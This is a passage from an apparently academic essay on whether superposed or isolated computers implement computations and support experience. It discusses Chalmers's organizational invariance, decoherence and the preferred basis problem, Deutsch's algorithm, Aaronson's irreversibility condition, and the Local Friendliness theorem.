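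The quantum freedom differs from the classical one in two ways. First, a medium voltage has a definite value under both groupings, so the circuit computes AND and OR at once without conflict. A quantum bit that is definitely 0 is not definitely $|+\rangle$ or $|-\rangle$, so the two descriptions can't both assign it a value. Second, classical relabelling can't reverse the direction of control between two fixed regions. If nothing on the right affects the complete state of the left part, no grouping of the left part's states will make it depend on the right. The controlled-NOT gate does affect the left bit, but the effect doesn't appear in the register values.

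Hemmo and Shenker argue that using a computer's surroundings to settle what it computes leads to an infinite regress. A keyboard, a screen and a user respond to some differences in voltage and not to others, but we can group the states of these surroundings in many ways too, so something else would have to single out one of those groupings. Hemmo and Shenker think the regress stops only if each kind of mental state is identical with a kind of physical state. Chalmers can't accept that solution, because he holds that neurons and silicon chips can support the same experience even though they are physically different.

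### Decoherence and stable patterns

Decoherence, the most popular candidate for fixing the basis, also depends on the surroundings. According to Blackshaw and Franklin, most Everettians use it to explain how the quantum state divides into branches, and Vaidman is the main exception. In an ordinary computer, decoherence favours the register basis, because most interactions depend on position.

Wallace's search for classical patterns relies on what he calls Dennett's criterion, after the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Under this criterion, a pattern is real if theories that include it are useful for explaining and predicting. So there are two cats if decoherence turns a superposed cat into two patterns that each behave like a cat.

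Franklin (2023), in *Incoherent?*, makes this idea more exact, using the example of a bouncing ball. The current positions of the ball's molecules determine how high it will bounce next. But once we know the height of this bounce and the rule connecting one bounce with the next, the molecular details add almost nothing to our prediction, so the height "screens off" the molecules. For Franklin, something new emerges when this screening off occurs and the larger-scale behaviour follows a new kind of law.

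Branches meet both conditions. Once decoherence has suppressed interference, the state of one branch is enough, for practical purposes, to predict its future, and the behaviour inside it follows approximately classical laws. While interference still matters, no basis is preferred and there are no separate worlds. Blackshaw and Franklin apply this to quantum computers, which work only as long as engineers prevent decoherence. On the decoherence view, the whole calculation therefore takes place in a single world. This contradicts the physicist David Deutsch's earlier argument that quantum computers are efficient because they calculate in parallel worlds.

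Some critics find this circular. Interference never disappears entirely, so Everettians have to ignore small terms. Dawid and Thébault objected in 2015 that a small amplitude seems negligible only if it means a small probability, and that Everettians can't speak of probabilities until they have observers and branches. Franklin answers with the example of Hyperion, a moon of Saturn that moves chaotically. Calculations that include decoherence predict that its motion will look classical, and this prediction isn't about probabilities. He also says that squared amplitudes can't be probabilities where interference is strong. They serve as weights for averaging, and other sciences use such weights to decide which details to ignore.

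### Whether a stable basis is a real one

Mulder (2024), in *The Classical Stance*, objects that decoherence gives one basis a special role in the dynamics, which is not the same as showing that its patterns are more real. He imagines a device that releases an anaesthetic gas if a particle's spin is up and does nothing if it is down. The result is a superposition of a sleeping cat and a waking one. One can write the same state in terms of

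$$|A\rangle = |\text{asleep}\rangle + |\text{awake}\rangle, \qquad |B\rangle = |\text{asleep}\rangle - |\text{awake}\rangle ,$$

where each label covers the spin and the apparatus as well as the cat. These terms also have a structure, although it isn't the structure of a cat. Mulder speaks of a "Hilbert space democracy" in which the mathematics treats all bases alike.

Mulder compares the decoherence basis to a special frame of reference in cosmology. Radiation left over from the early universe objectively picks out one state of motion as special, but that doesn't make descriptions from that frame truer than others, and relativity still treats all frames alike. Mulder accepts that decoherence is objective too. He thinks that Wallace also needs Dennett's criterion to justify favoring the decoherence basis, and that this criterion depends on disputed philosophical views. One is that a mathematical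 match between two theories is enough to find the objects of one in the other. Another is that usefulness can be a guide to what exists.

Hemmo and Shenker similarly conclude in *The preferred basis problem in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) that an Everettian has to add something to the quantum state and its evolution, so the theory may not be simpler than Bohm's or a collapse theory. The basis in which interference between the terms is exactly zero at each moment can change abruptly, so it can't account for ordinary experience. In the stable basis, interference is small but not zero. Describing the world less precisely doesn't solve the problem either, because some coarse quantities decohere and others don't, and we still need to know why we experience only those that do.

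In their 2026 survey, Blackshaw and Franklin accept parts of this criticism. They call the view that objects are patterns philosophically controversial, and say that detailed calculations for something like a cat are far beyond present methods. But they question whether Everettians need a unique division into worlds. If objects are patterns, several bases might be good enough.

Chalmers can give a better reply than Wallace can, because his definition of implementation requires reliable transitions. Suppose the air around the two-circuit device records the left voltage once per step. If the left circuit is in $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$, the recording doesn't disturb it. If it is in $|+\rangle$, it becomes entangled with the air, and a test would then find $|+\rangle$ or $|-\rangle$ with equal probability. So in the sum-and-difference basis, the left circuit agrees with the table only half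 the time. The device no longer implements the backward program, but it still implements the original one.

In this argument, we check whether the device satisfies each table. We don't assume that one basis is more real than another, or that computations exist because they are useful to someone. The regress that Hemmo and Shenker describe doesn't arise, because we need to know only whether the air disrupts the transitions, not what its states stand for.

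Mulder's distinction also matters less to someone who believes in organizational invariance. On that view, experience depends on which causal patterns occur, and the dynamics determine which ones do. Even if $|A\rangle$ and $|B\rangle$ are as real as a sleeping cat and a waking one, they produce no experience unless they have the right organization.

The reply assumes that computers have parts in separate regions of space that interact locally. Hemmo and Shenker would say that we know this from experience and can't derive it from Hilbert space. They are right, so Chalmers can claim that the Schrödinger equation and organizational invariance are enough only if the equation comes with this spatial structure. The assumption is modest, since classical physics makes it too. But Chalmers suspected that his requirement of separate regions was too strict, because of cases such as virtual memory.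 If he relaxed it, a part-state could perhaps be spread over the machine and the air, where the lost relation between the terms still exists. He would then have to exclude the backward program another way.

Hemmo and Shenker also argue that functionalism, the view that mental states are functional states, brings in non-physical facts unless each functional property is identical to a physical one. This is a serious objection to Everettians who want physics to be complete. It doesn't count against Chalmers's view, because he is a dualist and already accepts laws linking organization with experience.

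Decoherence doesn't select one exact basis. Mulder points out that a basis rotated slightly away from a good one will be nearly as good, and that decoherence takes time, so for a short period it may be unclear whether a new world has formed. Butterfield, in *Some Worlds of Quantum Theory*, discusses whether Saunders and Wallace are entitled to leave "branch" without a precise definition. This vagueness makes little difference to which program is running. Each part-state of the two-circuit device covers a range of voltages, so a slightly different basis gives the same table. But there may be no exact number of branches that contain the program.

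Someone who believes that organization alone is enough for experience can therefore use decoherence to find out which organization a machine has, but can't also make it a separate condition for consciousness. If the two-circuit device were sealed off from the air, it would still satisfy its original table, so by organizational invariance any experience that depended on that table would continue.

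### Consciousness as the source of the basis

Another approach uses the mind, rather than physics, to fix a preferred basis. In the late 1980s, David Albert and Barry Loewer, and separately Michael Lockwood, developed the many-minds interpretation. Blackshaw and Franklin describe it as having one physical world that never branches, while each observer's mind divides into several. Lockwood held that the nature of consciousness determines which properties of a brain have definite values in experience. The interpretation was popular only briefly. Its defenders have to explain what distinguishes one mind from another, how a mind divides, and what keeps minds matched to brains.

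Barnum's 1990 paper *The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics* explains the division of consciousness without adding anything to the usual evolution of the quantum state. When someone looks at Schrödinger's cat, their state becomes correlated with the cat's, and they enter a superposition of seeing it dead and seeing it alive. Barnum argues that this whole superposition isn't unified enough to be one state of consciousness, but that each of its two terms is, and that each has the right continuity of memory with what came before. So one consciousness becomes two, and this split follows from what it takes to be the same conscious subject over time.

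In theory, a physicist could reverse the process and rejoin the two streams of consciousness. Barnum notes that this would erase the observer's memory of the result, and perhaps of everything else since the split.

Barnum responds to the objection that psychology shouldn't determine the outcome of a physical process. He argues that every physical theory needs some account of how people observe things, even a rough one about eyes and instruments. He thinks quantum mechanics needs a slightly better one, which includes what makes experience unified. The basic laws still don't mention minds, and he contrasts this with Wigner's proposal, in which minds change the quantum state.

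Blackshaw and Franklin report that Vaidman also attributes the choice of basis to the observer's nature and to the concepts she uses to describe the world. Critics call this circular, because it picks out the familiar branches by referring to the experience that the branches are supposed to explain. In a passage that Hemmo and Shenker quote, Vaidman replies that a simple definition is legitimate if observation confirms it. He also argues on physical grounds that a world has to last at least as long as it takes to recognise an experience, which is about a tenth of a second. Because interactions are local, only branches in which large objects have definite positions are stable enough.

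Hemmo and Shenker ask why a world has to be stable. Creatures like us couldn't evolve or survive in an unstable one, but Hemmo and Shenker say this would be "just bad luck for us" and doesn't constrain physics, because the laws apply equally to universes without life. If stability is a condition for being a world, they think Everettians should add it as a further assumption. They compare it with the past hypothesis in statistical mechanics, an assumption about the early universe that physicists add to explain why entropy increases toward the future.

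A conscious subject needs states that last but can also change in response to other things. Stability alone isn't enough, because the energy states of an isolated system are more stable than any branch. Nothing ever happens in them, so nobody in such a state could form a memory or recognise anything. The need for both stability and change is a requirement on organization, which suggests a way out of the circle. For each possible basis, we can work out how the system is organized in it and ask whether that organization could support a unified subject with lasting memories. This test uses a theory of consciousness but doesn't assume in advance which basis will pass.

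Used this way, Barnum's conditions are compatible with organizational invariance, because they only specify which kinds of organization are enough for a mind. But more than one basis could meet the conditions, and then consciousness wouldn't determine a unique one. Lockwood's approach can guarantee a unique basis if a basic law ties experience to particular properties of the brain. Under such a law, however, two systems with the same organization might differ in experience because one has that organization in the favoured basis and the other has it in a different one. Anyone who accepts invariance has to reject such a law, or at least show that the favoured properties are themselves organizational.

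### Classical worlds at the bottom

The basis problem doesn't arise if each world is classical from the start. Stoica (2024), in *Classical Many-Worlds Interpretation*, builds such a theory. He begins with a single classical world, where probability only expresses our ignorance. He then supposes that many classical worlds exist together, each with a definite value for every basic property. An observer can be uncertain which world they are in, so the probability of an outcome is the fraction of worlds where it happens. If a cat gets milk in four worlds and broccoli in two, the probability of milk is 2/3.

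Stoica then lets each world change randomly, while the distribution of all the worlds evolves according to a deterministic law. A world no longer has a fixed identity over time. He says that the finished theory is equivalent to quantum field theory and that the large-scale world looks classical because each of the worlds is classical.

This suits Chalmers's definition of implementation well. In any one world at any one time, every register has a definite value, so no part of the machine is in two formal states at once. The superposed machine is squaring 5 in some worlds and 10 in others. The states $|R_+\rangle$ and $|R_-\rangle$ describe collections of worlds, so they can't replace $|P\rangle$ and $|Q\rangle$ as starting states for OPUS'.

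Implementation involves causes over time, and if worlds don't keep their identity, it isn't obvious that the machine holding [0, 1] in one world causes the machine in any particular world to hold [1, 1] a moment later. Barnum describes a similar problem in John Bell's 1981 version of Everett's theory, which has a world for each arrangement of particles but no links between worlds at different times. Bell called the result "solipsism of the present moment", since a person's memories needn't match anything that happened in their own world's past. One can connect the worlds into histories, but Barnum notes that there are many ways to do so and that we don't seem able to find out by observation which is right.

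The earlier calculation with register projections gives a partial answer. If squared length measures the number of worlds, then all the worlds whose registers hold $x$ are followed by an equal number whose registers hold $g(x)$, the list that the program produces next. The program describes how groups of worlds follow one another, even if no individual world has a continuous history. Whether this is enough for causation is open to dispute, but Chalmers's definition requires reliable transitions, and the groups provide them.

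The theory needs extra structure to specify which properties are the classical ones, because the Schrödinger equation doesn't. If the theory is also equivalent to quantum field theory, no experiment could confirm the choice. Hemmo and Shenker object that Everettians lose their claim to simplicity, and this objection is stronger against this theory than against decoherence.

Organizational invariance is compatible with such a theory, but it would apply only to organization among the classical properties. An identical pattern in the sum-and-difference basis would produce no experience. Chalmers could accept this restriction as a rule about what may be a part-state, like his requirement of separate regions. He would still face the classical freedom to interpret one physical system as performing different computations. The circuit with three voltage levels computes both AND and OR even when every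 voltage is definite, and Stoica's own argument about computers uses this kind of ambiguity.

### Minds in many decompositions

As a fallback, Chalmers would drop the preferred basis and allow minds in several decompositions of the same state, although he suspects that only some would be coherent enough to matter. This option is the most faithful to organizational invariance, because it counts every organization wherever it occurs and adds no rule for choosing between bases. But it might allow so many minds that the contradiction from the previous section returns.

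The problem needn't return if each decomposition has to satisfy the definition of implementation on its own. OPUS went wrong by attributing to a state the computations of any state it overlapped. Without that rule, a machine in the state $|Q\rangle$ doesn't square 5 merely because $|Q\rangle$ is a combination of $|R_+\rangle$ and $|R_-\rangle$. There would have to be a list of part-states in separate regions that goes through the squaring of 5 and satisfies the rest of the program's table. In an ordinary computer, the surroundings disrupt the transitions in a rotated basis, and gates such as AND destroy that basis's definite values. The energy basis has no transitions. So most decompositions contain no rival program, which gives Chalmers's suspicion some physical support.

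Hemmo and Shenker ask why, if all bases are equal, we don't experience the present moment in an unstable one. Their opponents can say that a person who did wouldn't survive, but this explains only why the experience wouldn't last. Chalmers can answer that no such experience occurs even for a moment. A state implements a computation only because of what it would reliably lead to, and a pattern in an unstable basis doesn't reliably lead to anything.

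Mulder discusses a related point by Wallace, who drew on work by Saunders. Wallace said that a system that stored its memories in states outside the decoherence basis would soon lose them. Mulder compares this to explaining why the Earth is at a comfortable distance from the sun. There are so many planets that some were bound to have suitable conditions, and living things can only find themselves on one of those. Similarly, anyone who can remember and ask questions will find that their memories belong to a stable basis, even if physics treats all bases alike.

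Another difficulty comes from the Kochen–Specker theorem, which shows that for all but the simplest quantum systems, one can't give every measurable quantity a definite value at once while keeping the proper relations among the values. Hemmo and Shenker mention in a note that treating every structure in Hilbert space as a real world might lead to such a contradiction. The contradiction would arise if all the worlds had to share one set of values, but on Chalmers's view, a value belongs to a subject in a particular decomposition, and subjects in different decompositions don't have to agree.

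The remaining case is the isolated machine, where nothing outside disrupts the other bases. If the ideal two-circuit device is in the state $|01\rangle$, then in the sum-and-difference basis it is in a superposition of all four combinations, with amplitudes of equal size. At each step, three of the terms exchange places in the reverse order, while the fourth stays where it is. If every term counts toward what is implemented, the backward program is running three times in a device that runs forward, but if a program needs parts in definite states, the backward program isn't running at all. The state $|W\rangle$ raised the same problem in the register basis, so someone who accepts invariance and gives up on a preferred basis still has to decide which terms of a superposition can implement a computation.

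## Computers that leak information and computers that are isolated

An ordinary chip is never isolated, because it gives off heat and radiation that soon spread traces of its register values into the matter around it. A quantum computer has to avoid this, since every such trace weakens the interference it relies on. Engineers could in principle build Vaidman's squaring machine to leak information or to be isolated. Both versions would go through the same steps, but in practice only the isolated one would let an experimenter make the branches of a superposed run interfere afterwards.

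### How quickly interference disappears

Suppose the machine, including the particle and the key-pressing device, starts on 5 and 10 at once, in the state $|R_+\rangle$. Reading the display can't confirm the superposition, because the display shows 25 or 100, just as it would if someone had tossed a coin to choose the key. The experimenter has to measure whether the entire machine is in $|R_+\rangle$ or $|R_-\rangle$. If no information has leaked out, the result is always $|R_+\rangle$.

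If one photon escapes, and its states after the two runs overlap by 0.9, the probability of finding $|R_+\rangle$ drops from 1 to 0.95. This probability is $\tfrac12(1 + r)$, where $r$ is the overlap. If more particles escape independently, their overlaps multiply, so $n$ particles with an overlap of 0.9 each give a total overlap of $0.9^n$.

| Escaped particles | Remaining overlap | Probability of $\lvert R_+\rangle$ |
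|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.503 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.50001 |

After 100 particles, an experimenter would need more than a billion trials to tell the result from a fair coin. Fainter traces have the same effect if there are more of them. With an overlap of 0.999 per particle, 10,000 particles have a combined overlap of about 0.00005. A warm surface that radiates one watt gives off roughly $10^{20}$ infrared photons a second. Most of these photons would be the same whichever number the machine was squaring, and so would have no effect, but a tiny fraction that differed would be enough to hide the interference.

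This happens even if nobody looks at the photons. Both runs keep their full amplitudes, so on the Everett interpretation both computations remain after the leak, but the experimenter can no longer recombine them.

### Undoing a run

If nothing escapes, the experimenter can run the machine backwards. A reversible version of the squaring program keeps its input and writes the answer in an empty register, so a run on both inputs goes

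$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|5, 0\rangle + |10, 0\rangle\big) \;\longrightarrow\; \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|5, 25\rangle + |10, 100\rangle\big).$$

Applying the inverse of each gate in reverse order restores the machine's initial state. This removes the answers 25 and 100, along with every other trace of the calculation inside the machine. The operator knows that the calculation ran, but no measurement on the machine could confirm it.

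If the answer were copied into a notebook before the reversal, the registers would still return to their starting values, but the notebook would contain 25 in one term and 100 in the other. A single perfect record of the run like this removes all the interference.

A note that is the same in both terms does no harm. Both 25 and 100 are divisible by 25, so suppose the machine checks this and prints "divisible by 25" before the reversal. The state is then

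$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|5, 25\rangle + |10, 100\rangle\big)\,|\text{divisible by 25}\rangle ,$$

and the experimenter can undo the calculation while keeping the note. A superposed run can leave behind a true statement about itself as long as the statement doesn't help anyone tell the terms apart.

### A gate that makes terms cancel

So far each term has followed the program as if the other weren't there. A Hadamard gate, which is one of the basic operations of a quantum computer, breaks this pattern. It turns $|0\rangle$ into $|+\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ into $|-\rangle$. Applied to an equal sum of 0 and 1, it gives

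$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0\rangle + |1\rangle\big) \;\longrightarrow\; \tfrac12\big(|0\rangle + |1\rangle\big) + \tfrac12\big(|0\rangle - |1\rangle\big) = |0\rangle .$$

The display never shows 1, because the two terms' contributions to $|1\rangle$ have opposite signs and cancel. If the terms were separate machines, each would show 1 half the time, because either term alone would lead to 0 or 1 with equal probability.

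The gate is still linear, but the sum no longer contains everything each term would have produced. The earlier derivation with register projections excluded gates like this one, which turn a definite register value into a superposition.

If a photon escapes the computer carrying a perfect record of the bit, the terms of the superposition can't cancel, so the computation can again be described separately in each term. An ordinary chip leaks so much information that its terms never interfere in this way. In an isolated computer, whether the terms interfere depends on which gates come next.

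### Whether the terms are separate computations

Deutsch devised a small algorithm that depends on this cancellation. Given a gate that computes an unknown function $f$ from one bit to one bit, it determines whether $f(0) = f(1)$. A classical computer has to evaluate $f$ twice to find out, but a quantum computer needs to use the gate only once. The gate acts on two bits and adds $f(x)$ to the second when the first is $x$. The operator prepares the bits in the state $|+\rangle|-\rangle$, applies the gate, then applies a Hadamard gate to the first bit and reads it. The result is 0 if the two values of $f$ are equal and 1 if they differ.

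In *Quantum Computation and Many Worlds*, Hewitt-Horsman explains the algorithm as classical calculations that run in parallel and then interfere. She distinguishes a branch, which decoherence keeps stable, from a "computational world", a pattern inside the computer that only has to last long enough to be useful. The experimenter and the computer stay in one branch throughout. This fits Blackshaw and Franklin's claim that the whole calculation takes place in a single world, because they use "world" to mean what she calls a branch.

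While the gate acts, one pattern contains $f(0)$ and another contains $f(1)$, and they don't interfere. Hewitt-Horsman counts them as two computational worlds because they don't interfere and because this explains how a single use of the gate can reveal a fact about both values. The worlds lose their identity during the final Hadamard gate. The physicist Richard Jozsa had objected that one can't say afterwards which world the computer had been in. She replies that asking which one makes no sense, because the computer's state contained all of them.

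The physicist Andrew Steane had argued against such descriptions in *A quantum computer only needs one universe*. He writes that a quantum computer performs many computations at once only in a "highly qualified and to some extent misleading sense", and thinks it is better seen as a small process that exploits the correlations of entanglement. One of his arguments is that a quantum computation yields no more information than a classical one of the same length. Another is that $2^N$ classical computers working in parallel would be sensitive to errors of about one part in $2^N$, whereas a quantum computer with $N$ quantum bits tolerates much larger errors.

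Hewitt-Horsman answers that an observer ends up in only one of the worlds and so can read only the information in that world. Errors affect quantum and classical computers differently because a disturbance in a quantum computer affects all its worlds alike, whereas a fault in one classical computer doesn't affect the others. This explains Steane's figures, but Hewitt-Horsman thereby concedes to him that the worlds share one set of hardware.

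Steane also compares the terms of a superposition to the pure tones that a sound wave can be analysed into, which nobody regards as separate things. Hewitt-Horsman replies that such components don't evolve independently, so treating them as real explains nothing. Components of waves that distort one another, such as breaking waves at sea, don't evolve independently, but those of quiet sound in still air do. For quiet sound, her reply can therefore rest only on whether treating the components as real is useful.

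In *The Philosophy of Quantum Computing* (2021), the philosopher of physics Michael Cuffaro notes that only one of the function's values is accessible in a given run. He also notes that the number of worlds in a state depends on the basis, since a state with two worlds in the register basis can have just one in the basis of $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$. Deutsch's algorithm shows how serious this problem is. If $f(x) = x$, the supplied gate is the controlled-NOT, whose direction of control depends on the basis. In the basis of $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$, both bits have definite values throughout, so there is one computation, and its result is the change in the first bit, which the operator then reads. In the register basis, there are several terms and the first bit never changes.

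Both descriptions are correct. Contact with air would disrupt one of them, but an isolated machine has no such contact with its surroundings. The algorithm therefore gives little support to the claim that two evaluations really took place. A program complicated enough to simulate a mind would give more support. Such a program would use AND operations, so it would look like a classical calculation in the register basis but not in the rotated one.

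Cuffaro's other example is the cluster-state computer. Its operators prepare a large entangled state and then measure the quantum bits one by one, using the results so far to choose how to measure the next. *On the Physical Explanation for Quantum Computational Speedup* (2013) argues that no preferred basis emerges from this process and that none can be chosen in advance on principle. Parallel worlds therefore do not explain how such a computer works. Since cluster-state computers can solve the same problems as those built from gates, Cuffaro concludes that something else must explain the speed of quantum computers.

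Deutsch thought otherwise, and challenged those who believe in a single universe to explain how a quantum computer could factor a large number. The calculation seems to use about $10^{500}$ times the resources we can see, and the visible universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that one can accept these vast resources and still say that there is a single, quantum-mechanical universe. Taking parallel universes too literally also leads to mistakes, such as the belief that a thousand quantum bits can store $2^{1000}$ ordinary ones. Hewitt-Horsman doesn't claim that quantum computing proves the Everett interpretation, and says so again in *An introduction to many worlds in quantum computation* (2008).

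Chalmers could count the terms of the superposition as separate computations while the gates keep the register values in each term definite, because each term then follows the program. He could no longer count them separately once a Hadamard gate mixed them. If the terms contained digital minds, those minds would exist only between two operations chosen by an engineer, and the second operation would merge them.

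### What an isolated program would report

Asking the program might not settle the matter. Aaronson's *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* retells a story by the physicist John Preskill in which people in the far future have a quantum computer that can converse like a human being. They ask it to factor a 10,000-digit number, and then ask whether it felt itself split into many copies while it worked. The computer thinks for a while and answers that it might have known before, but now it can't remember.

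The joke is accurate. The factoring succeeds only if the terms interfere at the end, and any lasting memory of what happened in one term would prevent that. But the program can answer a question that doesn't distinguish the terms. Suppose a digital mind has seen the numeral 5 in one term and 10 in the other, and someone asks whether it sees exactly one definite number. It would answer "yes" if it had seen only the 5 and "yes" if it had seen only the 10. By linearity, the superposed program goes to

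$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|\text{saw 5}\rangle + |\text{saw 10}\rangle\big)\,|\text{``yes''}\rangle ,$$

so it answers "yes" with certainty.

David Albert described this result in his 1992 book *Quantum Mechanics and Experience*. He used the name "bare theory" for quantum mechanics without collapse and without anything added to replace it. An observer in the bare theory says that it saw a definite result, even when there is no particular result that it says it saw. If the program looks at the numeral twice, it says that it saw the same thing both times. If two programs look and compare results, they say that they agree. But asking the program which number it sees produces a superposition of the program saying "5" and the program saying "10", so there is no definite answer.

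On Albert's reading, the program is mistaken about itself. It sincerely reports a definite belief about the number, but it believes neither that the number is 5 nor that it is 10. Chalmers would say that there are two subjects and both are right. A third possibility, which Wigner found absurd, is that an observer in a superposition is "in a state of suspended animation" until someone asks what he saw. The answer "yes" is compatible with all three descriptions. The program's wiring and the linearity of the Schrödinger equation guarantee that answer, just as the set-up of Chalmers's dancing-qualia experiment guarantees a report of constant red.

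The guarantee also requires the program to be working, and to have understood the question, in every term. If the program has crashed in a third term, the state is a superposition of saying "yes" and saying nothing. An Everettian would expect the states of real observers to contain many such terms, so the bare theory doesn't generally predict that an observer definitely reports anything.

In *Quantum theory as a universal physical theory* (1985), Deutsch had turned a report of this kind into an experiment. An artificial observer runs on a quantum computer, with a memory that experimenters can control completely. A particle starts in the state $|+\rangle$, and the observer checks whether it is 0 or 1. The observer then writes down that it has seen exactly one of the two results, without writing which. The whole system is now in the state

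$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0\rangle|\text{saw 0}\rangle + |1\rangle|\text{saw 1}\rangle\big)\,|\text{``I saw exactly one''}\rangle .$$

Next, the experimenters reverse the observation but leave the note unchanged. This returns the observer's memory to its blank starting state. They then test whether the particle is in $|+\rangle$ or $|-\rangle$. If nothing collapsed, the particle is back in $|+\rangle$, so they find $|+\rangle$ every time. If the state collapsed when the observer saw a result, the particle was left in 0 or 1, and they find $|-\rangle$ in half of the trials.

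Finding $|+\rangle$ every time would rule out theories in which such an observation causes collapse. Together with the note, it would show that a system can claim to have seen one result while both terms can still interfere. It would not show that two subjects had each seen something, because Bohm's theory predicts the same outcome with one set of particles, and the Schrödinger equation predicts it whether or not the computer has any experience. The observer couldn't settle the question either, because its memory of what it saw would be gone and it could only read its own note.

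### Aaronson's condition for consciousness

In *Interpretive cards*, Aaronson asks what, if anything, it would be like to be held in a superposition of two thoughts, $|A\rangle$ and $|B\rangle$, and then measured in the basis of their sum and difference. His 2014 talk on quantum computers and experience, which he told readers not to take seriously, explores the idea that it wouldn't be like anything.

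The proposal is that a conscious system must take part in the arrow of time, the difference between past and future that appears in irreversible processes. It must continually amplify microscopic fluctuations into lasting large-scale records as part of how it works. This condition is meant to be necessary but not sufficient. It doesn't require the brain to be a quantum computer or give consciousness any role in producing decoherence.

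Aaronson admits that he has no convincing argument for the condition from first principles, but he recommends it because it would dispose of several puzzles. In one of them, a quantum computer simulates someone's brain by running a calculation $U$. To make the terms interfere, the computer usually has to clear its intermediate results by then running the inverse, $U^{-1}$. Does the simulated person have the same experiences again during $U^{-1}$, or have them in reverse? Or does nobody experience anything, since $U$ followed by $U^{-1}$ amounts to doing nothing?

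Another puzzle adapts a method, partly due to Vaidman, for finding out whether a package contains a bomb with very little risk of setting it off. Here the package is a simulated brain, and the experimenter wants its answer to a yes-or-no question. The computer consults the simulation about $1/\varepsilon$ times, each time with only a small amplitude $\varepsilon$. If the simulated person's answer is "yes", the total probability that the simulation ever ran is about $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ equal to 0.001, the experimenter learns this answer after about a thousand attempts, with only about a one-in-a-thousand probability that the simulation ran. The puzzle is whether the whole system is conscious or only a tiny part of its quantum state. Under Aaronson's condition, the simulations in both puzzles are not conscious, because they work only if they don't decohere.

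This conflicts with Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance. A program can have the same parts and transitions whether or not the machine is isolated, so by that principle it has the same experiences. Chalmers could also answer the first puzzle, at least in outline. During $U^{-1}$ the states occur in reverse order under different rules, so the reversed run implements a different automaton. It therefore need not produce the same experience again, and the forward run still happened even if someone later undid it.

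A computer can leak information and still fail Aaronson's condition. An ordinary computer produces plenty of heat, but someone could measure the voltages in its transistors without damaging it, copy them, and predict everything it will do. Aaronson calls a level of description that allows this a "clean digital abstraction layer". The computer's irreversibility doesn't count because its heat has nothing to do with how it processes information. He considers it an open question whether brains have a clean digital layer, and he would give up the proposal if they turned out to have one.

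One of Aaronson's readers, signing as Wolfgang, proposed a hard case. An isolated quantum computer is thinking, and photons leave it through a channel with a movable mirror at the end. In one position, the mirror sends the photons back, and the computer's evolution remains reversible. In the other, it lets them escape into space forever. A radioactive device puts the mirror in either position with equal probability. Is the computer conscious half the time, always, or in a superposition of being conscious and not conscious?

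Aaronson chose none of these. He said that if someone could have restored reversibility, that is a clue that there was no consciousness to begin with, even if the photons do escape. Similarly, he took being able to copy a program perfectly as evidence that the program was never conscious, though the act of copying doesn't make the original unconscious.

This answer has the advantage, which he doesn't mention, of avoiding Chalmers's objection to dancing qualia. That objection would apply if experience depended on the mirror's position, because moving the mirror back and forth would switch the experience on and off while the program's output stayed the same. But the answer makes present experience depend on what someone could do far away or much later. Aaronson accepts that one might have to look billions of years ahead to know whether a record was really irreversible. He also accepts that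 if aliens could seal off the Earth and make everything on it reversible, without invading anyone's brain, his view would be wrong, given that people are conscious. He thinks the expansion of the universe prevents this, because light that has left the Earth can travel beyond anyone's reach.

Chalmers's account of implementation also depends on what would happen in situations that don't occur, but only on how the machine's own parts would respond. Aaronson's condition depends on the surroundings as well. For example, a digital mind's hardware might constantly give off waste heat inside a sealed room that absorbs it. The hardware on its own behaves irreversibly, but an experimenter who controlled the whole room could reverse everything in it. On Aaronson's answer to Wolfgang, the mind isn't conscious, and opening the door wouldn't make it conscious, even though the hardware would work in the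 same way in a room that nobody could ever have sealed.

When another reader suggested treating consciousness as relative, Aaronson said he was happy with that. On this view, beings who could copy and rewind us should not regard us as conscious, but we should still regard one another as conscious. This removes the conflict over the sealed room, since the experimenter and the mind can each be right from their own position. But then there is no single fact about whether the mind feels anything, which was the original question.

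### The "thoughtful" Local Friendliness theorem

Physicists have recently combined Wigner's puzzle about observers with the method that John Bell used in 1964 to show that quantum mechanics conflicts with some natural assumptions about locality. In the simplest version, Charlie works in a sealed laboratory and Bob works far away. Each receives one of two entangled particles. Charlie measures his particle and gets a result $c$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Alice, who controls Charlie's whole laboratory, then chooses between two settings. With the first, she asks Charlie what he saw and adopts his result as her own. With the second, she reverses Charlie's observation, as in Deutsch's experiment, and measures the particle herself. Bob also chooses between two measurements.

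The original theorem used three assumptions, which together have the name Local Friendliness. Cavalcanti and Wiseman later restated them as two. Absoluteness of Observed Events means that whatever an observer sees is a single fact for everyone, so Charlie's result exists even when Alice erases it. Local Agency means that a free choice is correlated only with events that it could influence without exceeding the speed of light. Write $A_1$ and $A_2$ for Alice's results under her two settings, $B_1$ and $B_2$ for Bob's, and angle brackets for averages. The assumptions imply

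$$S = -\langle A_1B_1\rangle + \langle A_1B_2\rangle - \langle A_2B_1\rangle - \langle A_2B_2\rangle - 2 \;\le\; 0 .$$

To see why, take the runs in which Charlie saw $+1$. Alice's first setting then always gives $+1$, so the first two terms are $-\beta_1 + \beta_2$, where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are Bob's average results. Let $\alpha$ be Alice's average with her second setting. By Local Agency, none of these averages depends on the other person's choice of setting. Two results of $\pm1$ always satisfy $AB = |A + B| - 1$, so the remaining two terms add up to at most $2 - |\alpha + \beta_1| - |\alpha + \beta_2|$. Since $\beta_2 - \beta_1$ can't exceed $|\alpha + \beta_1| + |\alpha + \beta_2|$, all four terms add up to at most 2. The runs in which Charlie saw $-1$ work the same way.

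Quantum mechanics predicts that $S$ can reach $2\sqrt2 - 2$, or about 0.83. The derivation doesn't need Bell's assumption that hidden factors determine the results, but it does need Charlie to be an observer. Someone could therefore reject the conclusion by denying that he is one.

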